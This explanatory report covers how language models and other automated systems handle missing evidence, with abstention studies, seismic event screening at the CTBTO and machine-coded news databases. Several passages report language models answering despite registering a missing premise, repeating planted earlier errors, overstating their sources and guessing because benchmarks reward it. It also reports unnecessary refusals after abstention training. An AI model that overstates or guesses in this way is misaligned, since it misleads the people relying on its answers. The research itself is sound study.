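The researchers work partly for KoboToolbox, a humanitarian data platform that offers AI coding, though they published the results of all 46 configurations, including the bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the test answers in English from the researchers' outlines. Real interviews involve translation errors, dialects and interruptions, so scores in the field will probably be lower. As in the West African test, every model was given the complete text, so neither study shows how well a model would describe a camp where only a tenth of the residents had answered.

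### Weather forecasts from a fraction of the data

Weather forecasting shows that software can produce an accurate picture of a large area from sparse observations. A conventional forecast combines millions of measurements with a physical simulation to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, then runs the simulation forward. Aardvark Weather, which Anna Allen, Richard Turner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, replaces both stages with neural networks that turn observations from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons into a global forecast. It used about a tenth of the input data that conventional systems use and was more accurate than the US weather service's main global forecast on several variables.

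The system works from sparse inputs only when it makes a forecast. It was trained on decades of reconstructed global weather, which conventional physical models had produced from far more observations, so it could learn stable physical relations, such as how pressure over one ocean relates to wind over the next. No comparable archive exists for massacres or collapsed bridges.

Weather forecasting also benefits from frequent verification. If forecasters check one forecast a day at each of 5,000 weather stations, they collect 150,000 comparisons in a month. Neighbouring stations share errors, so these amount to far fewer independent tests, but they are still enough to show within weeks that a model runs too warm in the mountains or that a satellite instrument has begun to drift. For a damage model, the next comparable hurricane may be a year away, and it provides no test unless someone inspects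 the buildings. Weather forecasters also have the least evidence for the rarest storms.

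## Experiments that withhold evidence from language models

Researchers test how a language model responds when decisive evidence is missing. They take questions with known answers, remove or alter the evidence, and record how the responses change.

Suppose a model is given written reports on ten of fifty border sites, including site 7, and a researcher asks whether there is a launcher at site 7. The researcher then deletes the report on that site and repeats the question. The model should now abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. Other versions of the test replace the site 7 report with one about a neighbouring site, keep only a fragment of it, or add a statement that contradicts it.

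A model that answers without the report may still be right, because its training text contained the answer, the researcher overlooked a clue, or it guessed luckily. A quiz would mark that answer correct, but a commander has no way to tell it from a wrong guess. Researchers who report how often a model abstains on unanswerable questions also need to report how often it abstains on answerable ones, since a model that refused every question would score 100% on the unanswerable ones.

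### Too little evidence to answer

These experiments first need a standard for how much evidence is enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if a definite and plausible answer follows from it. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The answer need not be true, so a false report of an explosion counts as sufficient evidence of an explosion. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the definition correctly to 107 of 115 deliberately difficult examples, which makes it practical to check sufficiency automatically.

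The large models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered well from sufficient text but tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the text was insufficient. However, 35 to 62% of their responses to insufficient text were correct. Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose those correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence. This raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by 2 to 10%. The quiz questions were mostly about lasting facts, which a model may know from training. Models are unlikely to get even 35% of unsupported answers right when the questions are about current conditions, such as which bridges are standing this morning.

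*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about a dose per kilogram. For mathematics problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. The models almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions. A question about an unknowable subject is easy to recognise from its topic, but a case with one missing detail, the usual kind of gap in situational data, looks like any other case.

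Size made almost no difference to abstention among Meta's Llama models, although the largest had about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models, compared with their counterparts without it. Allowing longer reasoning generally lowered abstention further while raising accuracy on answerable problems. An instruction that encouraged abstention helped. The program that decided which responses counted as abstentions was right 88% of the time in a manual check, so small differences between models mean little.

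*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) kept the evidence in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams but replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose that option most often, in 38.2% of cases. The newer GPT-5 chose it in only 19.2%, though it had been more accurate on the original questions (83% against 78%).

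GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o but lowered its stated confidence more on the altered questions. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% on the altered ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. Wrong answers stated with more than 80% confidence made up 19% of GPT-5's responses and 43% of GPT-4o's. A hospital that ignored answers below 80% confidence would therefore have been safer with GPT-5.

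These rates probably exaggerate the problem. Each patient's description was still complete, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true. A doctor who knew the right treatment but did not find it on the list would want a "none of these" option, and might reasonably choose the nearest alternative. The result is clearer evidence of a preference for picking something from a list than of an inability to recognise missing evidence.

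### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, so researchers can check whether those steps mention a missing fact. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for two openly available models, using problems with a necessary premise removed. A second language model read the steps, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

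DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified the missing premise in its written reasoning steps in 45.3% of cases but abstained in only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. In about three-fifths of the cases where the steps identified the missing premise, the model answered anyway, typically by assuming a value for it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found the same mismatch between what reasoning models register internally and their final answers.

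Anyone who receives only the finished summary doesn't see this warning. An agency could recover some of it by having software search the intermediate steps for mentions of missing information. The search would take little effort, but in roughly half the cases the steps never mentioned the gap, so finding no mention would be weak evidence that nothing was missing.

Gu and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour by training the models to declare each question answerable or unanswerable before starting on a solution, and to stop if they declare it unanswerable. Abstention on incomplete problems rose to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and 72.4% for the Qwen model. However, the models also refused some problems unnecessarily, and the share of correct answers on complete problems fell from 91.8% to 86.8% and from 97.5% to 93.4%, respectively.

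The training does more good than harm only if evidence is missing often enough. For the DeepSeek model, it prevents about 70 unsupported answers per 100 incomplete questions and loses 5 correct answers per 100 complete ones. If both errors are equally bad, the benefit outweighs the harm once about 7% of questions are incomplete (70 × 0.07 is roughly 5 × 0.93). When 50 of 1,000 villages have reported, 95% of questions about individual villages are incomplete.

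Even without training, an instruction to check for missing information first raised abstention to 52.7% and 65.8%. It also lowered accuracy on complete problems by a few points.

### Unrelated text and remembered answers

The search step in an automated assessment nearly always returns something, and some of it concerns the wrong town or week. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, reproduced this situation with 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, they prepared two packets of the same size. One mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages written for other claims, and the other contained only such passages. The models could label a claim as supported, refuted, contested or lacking enough information.

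Given only unrelated passages, a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and 63% of those verdicts matched the fact-checkers' conclusions. The larger Qwen 3.5 27B reached a verdict on 21 claims, and 81% of those matched. Calling every claim "refuted" would have matched only 35% of the full set, so the verdicts were not random. The models may have remembered the subject, or some of the "unrelated" passages may have been relevant to the claim.

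When the evidence was included, the larger model's caution made it less accurate than the smaller one. It answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model, and got 156 claims right, compared with 186. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller model and the fact-checkers accepted the claim, but the larger model did not. An agency about to publish the names might still prefer the larger model's standard.

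Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure designed to tie every verdict to a source. Two models quote passages for or against the claim, software confirms that the quotations exist, and a third model decides what each quotation establishes. When the small model played every role and the evidence was withheld, the procedure still issued 38 verdicts. One was on the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals". The packet included a passage, written for a different claim, about a prank website called React 365. The procedure took the website to be the source of the vegan claim and judged the claim refuted. Because the quotation was genuine, a provenance record listing only sources and quotations would have shown no error, and a reviewer would have had to check whether the passage was about the same subject as the claim.

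Names can also prompt a model to answer from memory. If the evidence discusses only a company's products, a model asked who runs the company may name a former chief executive. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) test for this by replacing the names in the question and the evidence with invented ones. An answer drawn from the evidence should change with the names, while a remembered one usually won't. They make three such versions and keep the original answer only if the answers to at least two of them match it once the real names are restored.

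On a test with missing or misleading evidence, where the right response was always to abstain, GPT-5.1 abstained in 5.1% of cases with an ordinary prompt and 38.7% with a prompt that encouraged abstention. The sufficiency check from Joren and colleagues raised the figure to 70.7%, and the name-swapping method raised it to 70.1%. On a second set of questions, GPT-5.1 normally answered 91% correctly. The sufficiency check made the model abstain on half of these questions and cut its accuracy to 45%, while its accuracy with name-swapping was 93%.

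In a regional assessment, the same substitution could show whether a statement about a town comes from today's reports or from the town's reputation. It would also remove legitimate background knowledge, such as the fact that a district lies on a flood plain, so disagreement between the versions is a reason to check a statement but does not prove it wrong.

### How an earlier answer lowers abstention

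Many assessments update an earlier one, and the prompt may contain that earlier assessment along with any mistakes in it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) studied how such a mistake affects the next answer. They asked four open models 830 difficult questions without any evidence and kept the questions that each model got wrong. Then they asked these again with different amounts of evidence, sometimes placing the model's own wrong answer earlier in the conversation. Because each model had already got these questions wrong without evidence, it could rarely answer them correctly from memory alone.

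The table gives the share of responses in which each model abstained, averaged over the versions with and without an earlier answer.

| Model | Related text without the answer | Part of the evidence | Evidence including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

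Three of the models abstained far more often when the answer was missing, a better result than the older studies suggest. Nemotron hardly ever abstained. All four abstained less when they had part of the evidence, even though that part did not contain the answer. Some of the partial texts may have allowed an indirect inference, so some of these answers may have been justified.

A confident earlier answer in the conversation ("The answer is X") made Gemma much less likely to abstain. When the models were given related text that lacked the answer, the earlier answer lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points, from about 71% to 39%, and gpt-oss's by 6.7 points. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when there was no earlier answer. When the confident wrong answer was in the conversation, it still abstained on 190 of them, repeated the wrong answer on 160, and gave a different wrong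 answer on 31. The other two responses failed.

When a user pressured the models by claiming to be certain of the wrong answer and asking for confirmation, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed for Gemma. The user's wording may explain part of the rise, because refusing to confirm the claim counted as abstaining.

A confident earlier mistake usually had little effect on accuracy when the text included the answer. It changed the accuracy of Gemma, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss by two percentage points or less, but Nemotron's fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. An old error is therefore most likely to persist on days without new reports, which are most days in a region with poor coverage. If Monday's summary turns "possibly damaged" into "damaged", Friday's could still say "damaged" even though no new report had arrived.

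Hedging the earlier answer made models somewhat less likely to repeat its error. Across the four models, when the text lacked the answer but a model gave one anyway, it repeated the planted error 81.8% of the time after a confident statement and 58.6% of the time after "My best guess is X, but I'm not sure". A safer design would give the model the previous day's observations without the conclusions drawn from them, though Pagadala and colleagues did not test that.

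Two of the models also searched for evidence themselves. Even when the researchers put the page with the answer at the top of the first search results, these models opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an unhelpful passage. However, in 19 of 51 such runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer.

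### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. A model trained to score well therefore learns to guess. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

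Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the probability of being correct, is greater than t, the stated confidence threshold. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 points at t = 0.9.

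The rule can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose both classify 100 villages as damaged or undamaged and can leave any blank. Both have good evidence for 40 villages and get 38 of those right. The first system also guesses the other 60 and gets 33 right, while the second leaves them blank.

| System | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score without a penalty | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
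| Guesses | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 71 − 29 × 3 = −16 |
| Abstains | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 38 − 2 × 3 = 32 |

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms in a general test, because those harms depend on the application and the user. This is easier for a relief agency, which can estimate the harm its own mistakes would do. If sending a convoy to the wrong village does three times as much harm as sending it to the right one does good, the agency should set t at 0.75. The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, and an agency that wants usable probabilities still needs a measure such as the Brier score.

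Two training results support the argument. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive training stages of one model family and found that the last stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, made the models abstain less often. Gu and colleagues instead rewarded abstention in a simpler version of their training. The model earned a point for abstaining on an incomplete problem and nothing for answering it, and lost a point for abstaining on a complete one. Abstention on incomplete problems rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for one model and from 21.1% to 63.6% for the other. Rewards clearly affect abstention, but both models still answered more than a third of the incomplete problems.

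Better scoring would not remove the errors that arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts about small, remote villages, such as their populations, are probably similar, so a model's background knowledge is likely to be worst where observations are also scarcest.

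### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A penalty for wrong answers can work only if a model has an internal estimate of how likely it is to be right and that estimate influences whether it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found good evidence for both. They gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured the probability each model assigned to its choice, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than question difficulty did.

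To test cause and effect, the researchers changed the model's confidence directly. They recorded the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B on questions it answered with high and with low confidence, and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity during new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without the change, compared with 7.0% at the strongest setting in one direction and 66.5% in the other. Accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed between 53.7% and 59.2%, so the change affected the model's willingness to answer far more than its knowledge.

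Abstention was also poorly targeted. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right and 36.3% wrong. With it, the model got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. It gave up 33.7 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 22.9 wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, that is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 60%. All the questions had answers, so the experiment tests how models handle gaps in their own knowledge, not how they respond to a missing report.

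In the last stage, the researchers instructed the models to abstain below a stated confidence. A higher threshold produced more abstention, but the models did not apply the number literally. When its measured confidence was 80%, GPT-4o should have answered at any threshold up to 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it. An agency that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into a prompt therefore needs to measure the confidence below which the model actually abstains, and to repeat the measurement when it changes models.

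### Summaries that claim more than their sources

A model can also overstate its evidence without inventing anything, by leaving out the limits of what a source found. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes such as "the drug reduced pain in these patients" becoming "the drug reduces pain", or a finding becoming a recommendation.

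Most of the ten models wrote summaries that made broader claims than the original texts, even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. If 10% of the human summaries were too broad, about 35% of the models' would be. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but all ten are now out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

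The same change is easy to make in a damage report. "Of the 50 villages that have reported, 20 are badly damaged" becomes "40% of villages are badly damaged", which also covers the 950 villages that have not reported. A check for invented facts would pass the new sentence, because the 40% follows from figures in the source. Software could catch many such cases by requiring every figure in a summary to keep its denominator, area and date, and by comparing these with the source.

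### From single questions to whole regions

Results from question-answering tests apply best to narrow requests, such as whether a report mentions a collapsed bridge. A regional assessment contains many statements with different amounts of support, so even a low error rate can produce many errors. Gu and colleagues achieved an abstention rate of 88.5% at best. At that rate, a model asked about each of 950 villages that had sent no reports would still give an unsupported answer for about 109.

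Abstention is also inadequate for assessing a whole region, because an agency with reports from 50 of 1,000 villages still needs a range for the damage across all of them. Kirichenko and colleagues count an expression of uncertainty as an abstention, so their test would pass both a model that answered "between 2 and 97%" and one that gave a baseless range of 35 to 45%.

The experiments also remove evidence regardless of what the correct answer is, whereas after an earthquake the worst-hit villages may be the ones unable to report. A model could correctly decline to assess every village that sent no report and still treat the villages that did report as typical of the rest.

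No experiment described here included the leading models of late 2026. The most recent proprietary model tested was GPT-5.1, and the 2026 open models tested were much smaller than the leading ones. The results also show no consistent trend that could be used to estimate how the leading models would perform. Model size made no difference in the tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, the larger model abstained more in the fact-checking study, and GPT-5 abstained less than GPT-4o on the medical questions. The abstention rates should not be applied to current systems, which may be much better.

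A direct test would not be difficult to build. An evaluator could take a past earthquake for which inspectors visited all 1,000 villages, give a current model the reports from 50, and ask it to estimate the share of villages damaged, with an 80% range, and list the villages whose condition is unknown. One version would use 50 randomly chosen villages, and another the 50 that actually reported first. A third would add a confident but wrong summary from the previous evening. Repeating the test over a few dozen earthquakes would show whether the ranges contain the true share about 80% of the time, whether they widen when the reports are unrepresentative, and how far the estimate shifts towards the wrong summary.

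## Automatic event lists compared with later checking by experts

Some organisations collect evidence of this kind in their daily work, because their experts correct the software's output and they archive both versions. The best-documented example is the International Data Centre in Vienna, which searches signals from around the world for nuclear explosions. It is part of the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force.

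### Three automatic lists and a reviewed one

The centre covers the whole planet with few instruments. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of 321 planned stations were certified at the end of 2025. They record tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces. Underground explosions show up mainly as tremors, and the plan includes only 50 primary seismic stations, about one for every 10 million square kilometres, an area the size of Canada. These send data continuously, while 120 auxiliary stations send data on request.

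Software picks out signals at each station, then works out which signals from different stations came from the same event. It issues a first list within an hour, using data from the primary seismic stations and the underwater sensors. It then requests data on the listed events from auxiliary stations. A second list, after four hours, adds these data and the low-frequency sound, which travels slowly. A third, after six hours, includes data that arrived late. Member states can see all three lists before analysts check them.

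Analysts then go through every entry in the six-hour list. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes the errors they look for, which include missed events, false events (unrelated signals that happen to fit together), mixed events (signals from two real events merged into one) and split events (one real event that appears as two). After the corrections, about half as many events meet the centre's criteria.

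The Late Event Bulletin contains every event that analysts accept. The final Reviewed Event Bulletin contains only those that at least three primary stations recorded with enough usable measurements. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, report that it lists 34,000 to 39,000 events for most years since 2009.

Most entries in the one-hour list are errors. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 587,407 of its entries from 2013 to 2023 with the full reviewed list. It found a match for 41.63% of them, meaning an event within 5 degrees (about 550 km) and 60 seconds that shared signals from at least two stations. Some of the other entries were real events that the software had placed too far away.

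### How the software groups signals

The centre's older program, Global Association, dates from the 1990s. It divides the Earth's surface into cells, looks for combinations of signals that could have come from each cell, and resolves overlapping results with rules that are hard to tune. It uses only the stations that recorded a signal.

Analysts also look at the stations that recorded nothing. Suppose three signals fit an explosion in the Sahara, but four other stations detected nothing, and each had a 90% chance of detecting an explosion of that size. If the explosion was real and the stations' chances were independent, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). If each had only a 20% chance of detecting it, all four would miss it 41% of the time, so the missing detections would be only weak evidence against an explosion.

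Cohen and colleagues measured how much this information helps by training filters to remove false entries from the one-hour list, with each filter set to keep 95% of the valid ones. A simple filter that used an event's depth, magnitude and number of stations removed 30% of the false entries. Adding the fit of the recorded arrival times and signal strengths raised this to 35%, and adding the pattern of detecting and silent stations raised it to 59%. A more complex model with station-by-station data reached 72%. If 42% of the original entries are valid, this model would raise the share to about 70% but remove one valid event in twenty. The researchers kept location out of the simple filter's direct inputs because a government that knew where the filter was more likely to reject events could test a bomb there.

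NET-VISA, a newer program, includes silent stations in its calculations from the start. It began as a research project in 2009 and uses Bayes' rule to search for the set of events that best explains all the signals. It proposes an event for each signal, reassigns signals between events, and tries 100 random changes to each event's place, time and magnitude, keeping the best. It repeats the last two steps and finally deletes events with low scores. The score is a ratio:

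event score = P(the event happened and caused these signals) / P(there was no event and the signals were noise or echoes)

The calculation accounts for how often events occur at that place, how well each signal's timing, direction and strength fit, and how likely each silent station was to miss the event. In the Sahara example, suppose the odds of an event there at that time are 1 to 1,000 before any signals arrive, and each of the three signals is 50 times as likely to come from the event as from noise. The score is then 50³/1,000, or 125. Including the four silent stations multiplies the score by 0.0001, reducing it to 0.0125. NET-VISA deletes any event with a score below 1.

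A prior based on past earthquakes could make a monitoring system miss explosions in places where earthquakes don't happen. NET-VISA's developers therefore gave every place on Earth some chance of an event. They also checked the prior's effect on the score for North Korea's 2013 nuclear test. On their logarithmic scale, where contributions add up, the test's location lowered its score by 12.7 points, but the total was still 821.5. The largest such deduction anywhere that year was 23.8 points. A deduction of that size hardly matters for an explosion that many stations record clearly, but it could matter for a faint one with signals at only three or four stations, because its total would be much lower.

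### The older program against NET-VISA

The centre ran both programs on the same signals and compared their six-hour lists with the final bulletin for July 2018 to July 2019. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first two if each matched entry corresponds to one event.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the final bulletin that the list recovered | 69.75% | 86.36% |
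| Entries in the list with no match in the final bulletin | 55.90% | 52.54% |
| Missed events per 100 in the final bulletin | 30 | 14 |
| Unmatched entries per 100 events in the final bulletin | 88 | 96 |

NET-VISA cut the number of missed events by 55%, close to the 60% reduction that *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports from earlier work. A slightly smaller share of NET-VISA's entries were unmatched, but its list was longer, so analysts would have had slightly more entries to throw out.

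NET-VISA's balance of missed events and false alarms suits a treaty monitor better than the older program's. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes an error measure that counts a miss about ten times as heavily as a false alarm. With that weighting, the older program scores about 390 error points per 100 events and NET-VISA about 230.

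Results varied by region. NET-VISA listed 16% more events than the older program worldwide but more than twice as many in the eastern Mediterranean, probably because it made much more use of auxiliary stations. NET-VISA assigned 5,050 signals from one station on Crete to events in the region, while the older program assigned 331. Analysts confirmed at least some of the extra events, but a user in Greece or Turkey could not assume that the global error rates applied there.

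Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed the older program's list first and then NET-VISA's additional suggestions. In 2025 a working group of the treaty's signatories approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' new starting point. CTBTO's annual report records this approval but not the switch itself. The approved version is trained on about ten years of data instead of the most recent months. Shashkin and colleagues found in an eight-week test that this raised the share of recovered events only from 77% to 78%, but it also removes the risk that a failed weekly retraining disrupts operations.

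### What analysts add and change

Analysts also scan the recordings for events missing from the six-hour list. *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* (Ali and Alamneh, 2025) reported that scanning supplies about 17% of the final bulletin. Most of these events have magnitudes below 4.0. Analysts find some of them with help from NET-VISA, whose suggestions they can bring up with a button in their scanning tools.

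Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a similar figure of about 20% for the full reviewed list. Both figures are well below the 30% of events that the older program missed in 2018–2019, perhaps because the researchers matched events differently. Rambolamanana and colleagues used identification numbers, which an entry keeps even if an analyst moves the event and replaces most of its signals. The 2018–2019 comparison required the automatic and final versions of an event to share signals.

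An automatic event can match one in the reviewed list and still have needed large corrections. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, counted the changes that analysts made to signals from these stations in 2023. Analysts corrected the arrival time of 41.8% of the signals and the wave type of 32.8%. They also removed 14.2% from the events to which the software had assigned them. A state could often have relied on the automatic entry to learn that something had happened, but it would have needed the corrected entry to send inspectors to the right place.

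### Unmatched entries that were real

The 52.54% of NET-VISA's entries without a match can include real events, so this figure is not its false-alarm rate. From 2000 to 2024, analysts saved 1,019,870 events as real, but only 815,005 met the criteria for the final bulletin. The other 20% count as errors if a program lists them. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) found that the excluded share grew from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022 as more stations contributed data. The criteria date from a trial that preceded the present network and were meant partly to limit the analysts' workload.

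With 20% of the events they save excluded from the final bulletin, analysts save 25 additional events for every 100 in it. If NET-VISA had listed all 25, its share of false entries would have been about 39% instead of 52.54%.

Even 39% could be too high, because analysts also overlook real events. In one trial, two analysts re-examined three days of data and checked 116 NET-VISA events missing from the full reviewed list. They judged 42 to be real, but only 6 of those met the criteria for the final bulletin. A comparison with that bulletin would have counted the other 36 as errors by the program.

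An entry can also describe a real event badly. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues noted in a conference summary that their filter gave low scores to many events that analysts kept. The low scores pointed to errors in the data, and the same events scored much higher once analysts corrected those errors.

### How reliable the reviewers are

The reviewed lists used to judge the software depend partly on it, because analysts start from its suggestions. An event that neither program proposed is less likely to reach the final bulletin, so both programs look more complete than they are. NET-VISA also learns its probabilities from analysts' past decisions, so it may miss the same kinds of events they do. After analysts began using its suggestions in 2018, the full reviewed list grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day.

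A fairer test uses events that other seismologists have confirmed and located to within 5 km. For 2013, the older program's list, NET-VISA's list and the analysts' full list had 93 of these events in common. Another 93 appeared only in NET-VISA's list, and 8 only in the analysts'. This is strong evidence that analysts miss real events that software can find. But locating an event so precisely usually takes a dense local network, so the result may not hold for oceans and deserts. The test also can't measure how many false events a program lists, because it uses only confirmed ones.

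In September 2024 the CTBTO tested its reviewers by having a second bulletin produced separately for three days, several weeks after the first. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues compared the two in *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*. The targets were for the regular bulletin to contain at least 98% of the events in the second bulletin, and for no more than 4% of the regular bulletin's events to be missing from the second.

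| | Magnitude 4.0 and above | Magnitude 3.5 and above | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the second bulletin | 63 | 169 | 238 |
| Of these, also in the regular bulletin | 61 (96.8%) | 156 (92.3%) | 215 (90.3%) |
| Events only in the regular bulletin | 1 of 62 (1.6%) | 16 of 172 (9.3%) | 36 of 251 (14.3%) |

For magnitudes of 4.0 and above, the regular bulletin fell one event short of its first target. An unmuffled explosion of magnitude 4.0 in hard rock is equivalent to roughly 250 to 400 tonnes of TNT, which is tiny for a nuclear weapon. The two bulletins disagreed mostly about weaker events, and neither can be treated as ground truth. Some of the 36 extra events may be real and were missed by the second effort.

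These results indicate roughly the best score a program could achieve. If two careful human reviews agree on only about 90% of events, NET-VISA's 86.36% is not far behind. However, the two comparisons used different periods and matching rules, and the bulletin partly depends on NET-VISA. False entries are a much bigger problem for the software. In NET-VISA's list, 52.54% of events lacked a match, compared with 14.3% in the human bulletin.

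Analysts appear to miss the most events when a large earthquake sets off many aftershocks. In *Comprehensive recovery of a weak aftershock sequence in the North Atlantic*, Bobrov, Kitov and colleagues (2017) searched old recordings of an October 2011 sequence for signals that resembled those of known aftershocks, a method that can detect events too weak for ordinary processing. The final bulletin had listed 38 events from the sequence. Analysts checked the new candidates under the usual rules and added 26, so the bulletin had contained at most 59% of the qualifying events. The team had earlier found that the bulletin missed 50 to 70% of valid events in larger sequences. Error rates measured against such a bulletin are therefore least reliable after large earthquakes.

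Nearly all these figures are for earthquakes, most of them small. The older program detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. This is reassuring about tests of that size, but six cases provide little evidence about whether the program would detect a much smaller or deliberately concealed explosion.

### Machine-coded news

Software that extracts political events from news reports did much worse in a similar check. The two dominant databases of the 2010s were GDELT (Global Data on Events, Language and Tone) and ICEWS (Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, run by Lockheed Martin), which turned sentences into records of who did what to whom. Neither had a published version corrected by people, so outside researchers had to do the checking.

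Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) checked GDELT's protest records against the source articles they link to. They collected 344,481 records with working links, dated up to July 2014, then removed duplicates and used keyword filters and a trained classifier to find records of protests that had actually taken place. Only 21% of the links indicated a true protest. The rest included repeated reports, old protests mentioned in new articles, and stories about something else.

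ICEWS did better than GDELT. Among records that passed a keyword filter, about 80% of those from ICEWS described protests, compared with 49.5% of those from GDELT. The 21% figure for GDELT refers to records before filtering, so it should not be compared with the 80%. Fewer than 20% of ICEWS records were duplicates.

The two databases also disagreed about when protests happened. Across Latin America, the correlation between their daily counts averaged only 0.317. The correlation with a database that people had coded by hand from local and international news was 0.222 for GDELT and 0.229 for ICEWS. ICEWS had far more accurate records, but its counts matched the hand-coded ones hardly any better, possibly because it missed many protests or drew on different newspapers. Agreement improved for weekly and monthly counts and during large waves of protest, such as Venezuela's in early 2014. An analyst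 could have used either database to notice a national upheaval, but not to track day-to-day changes in protest.

These error rates are historical, since ICEWS ended in 2023. Its successor, POLECAT, uses trained language models, while the older systems relied largely on fixed word patterns. GDELT now machine-translates news from dozens of languages. Newer language models did much better in the tests on African events, but only on clean summaries.

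Later comparisons with researcher-coded databases still found serious faults in GDELT and ICEWS data from 2018 and 2019. GDELT recorded an article about the protection of cows in India as the use of military force. ICEWS listed 25 fights with artillery and tanks between the United States and Iran in Washington, when the two governments had only exchanged angry words. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occurred.

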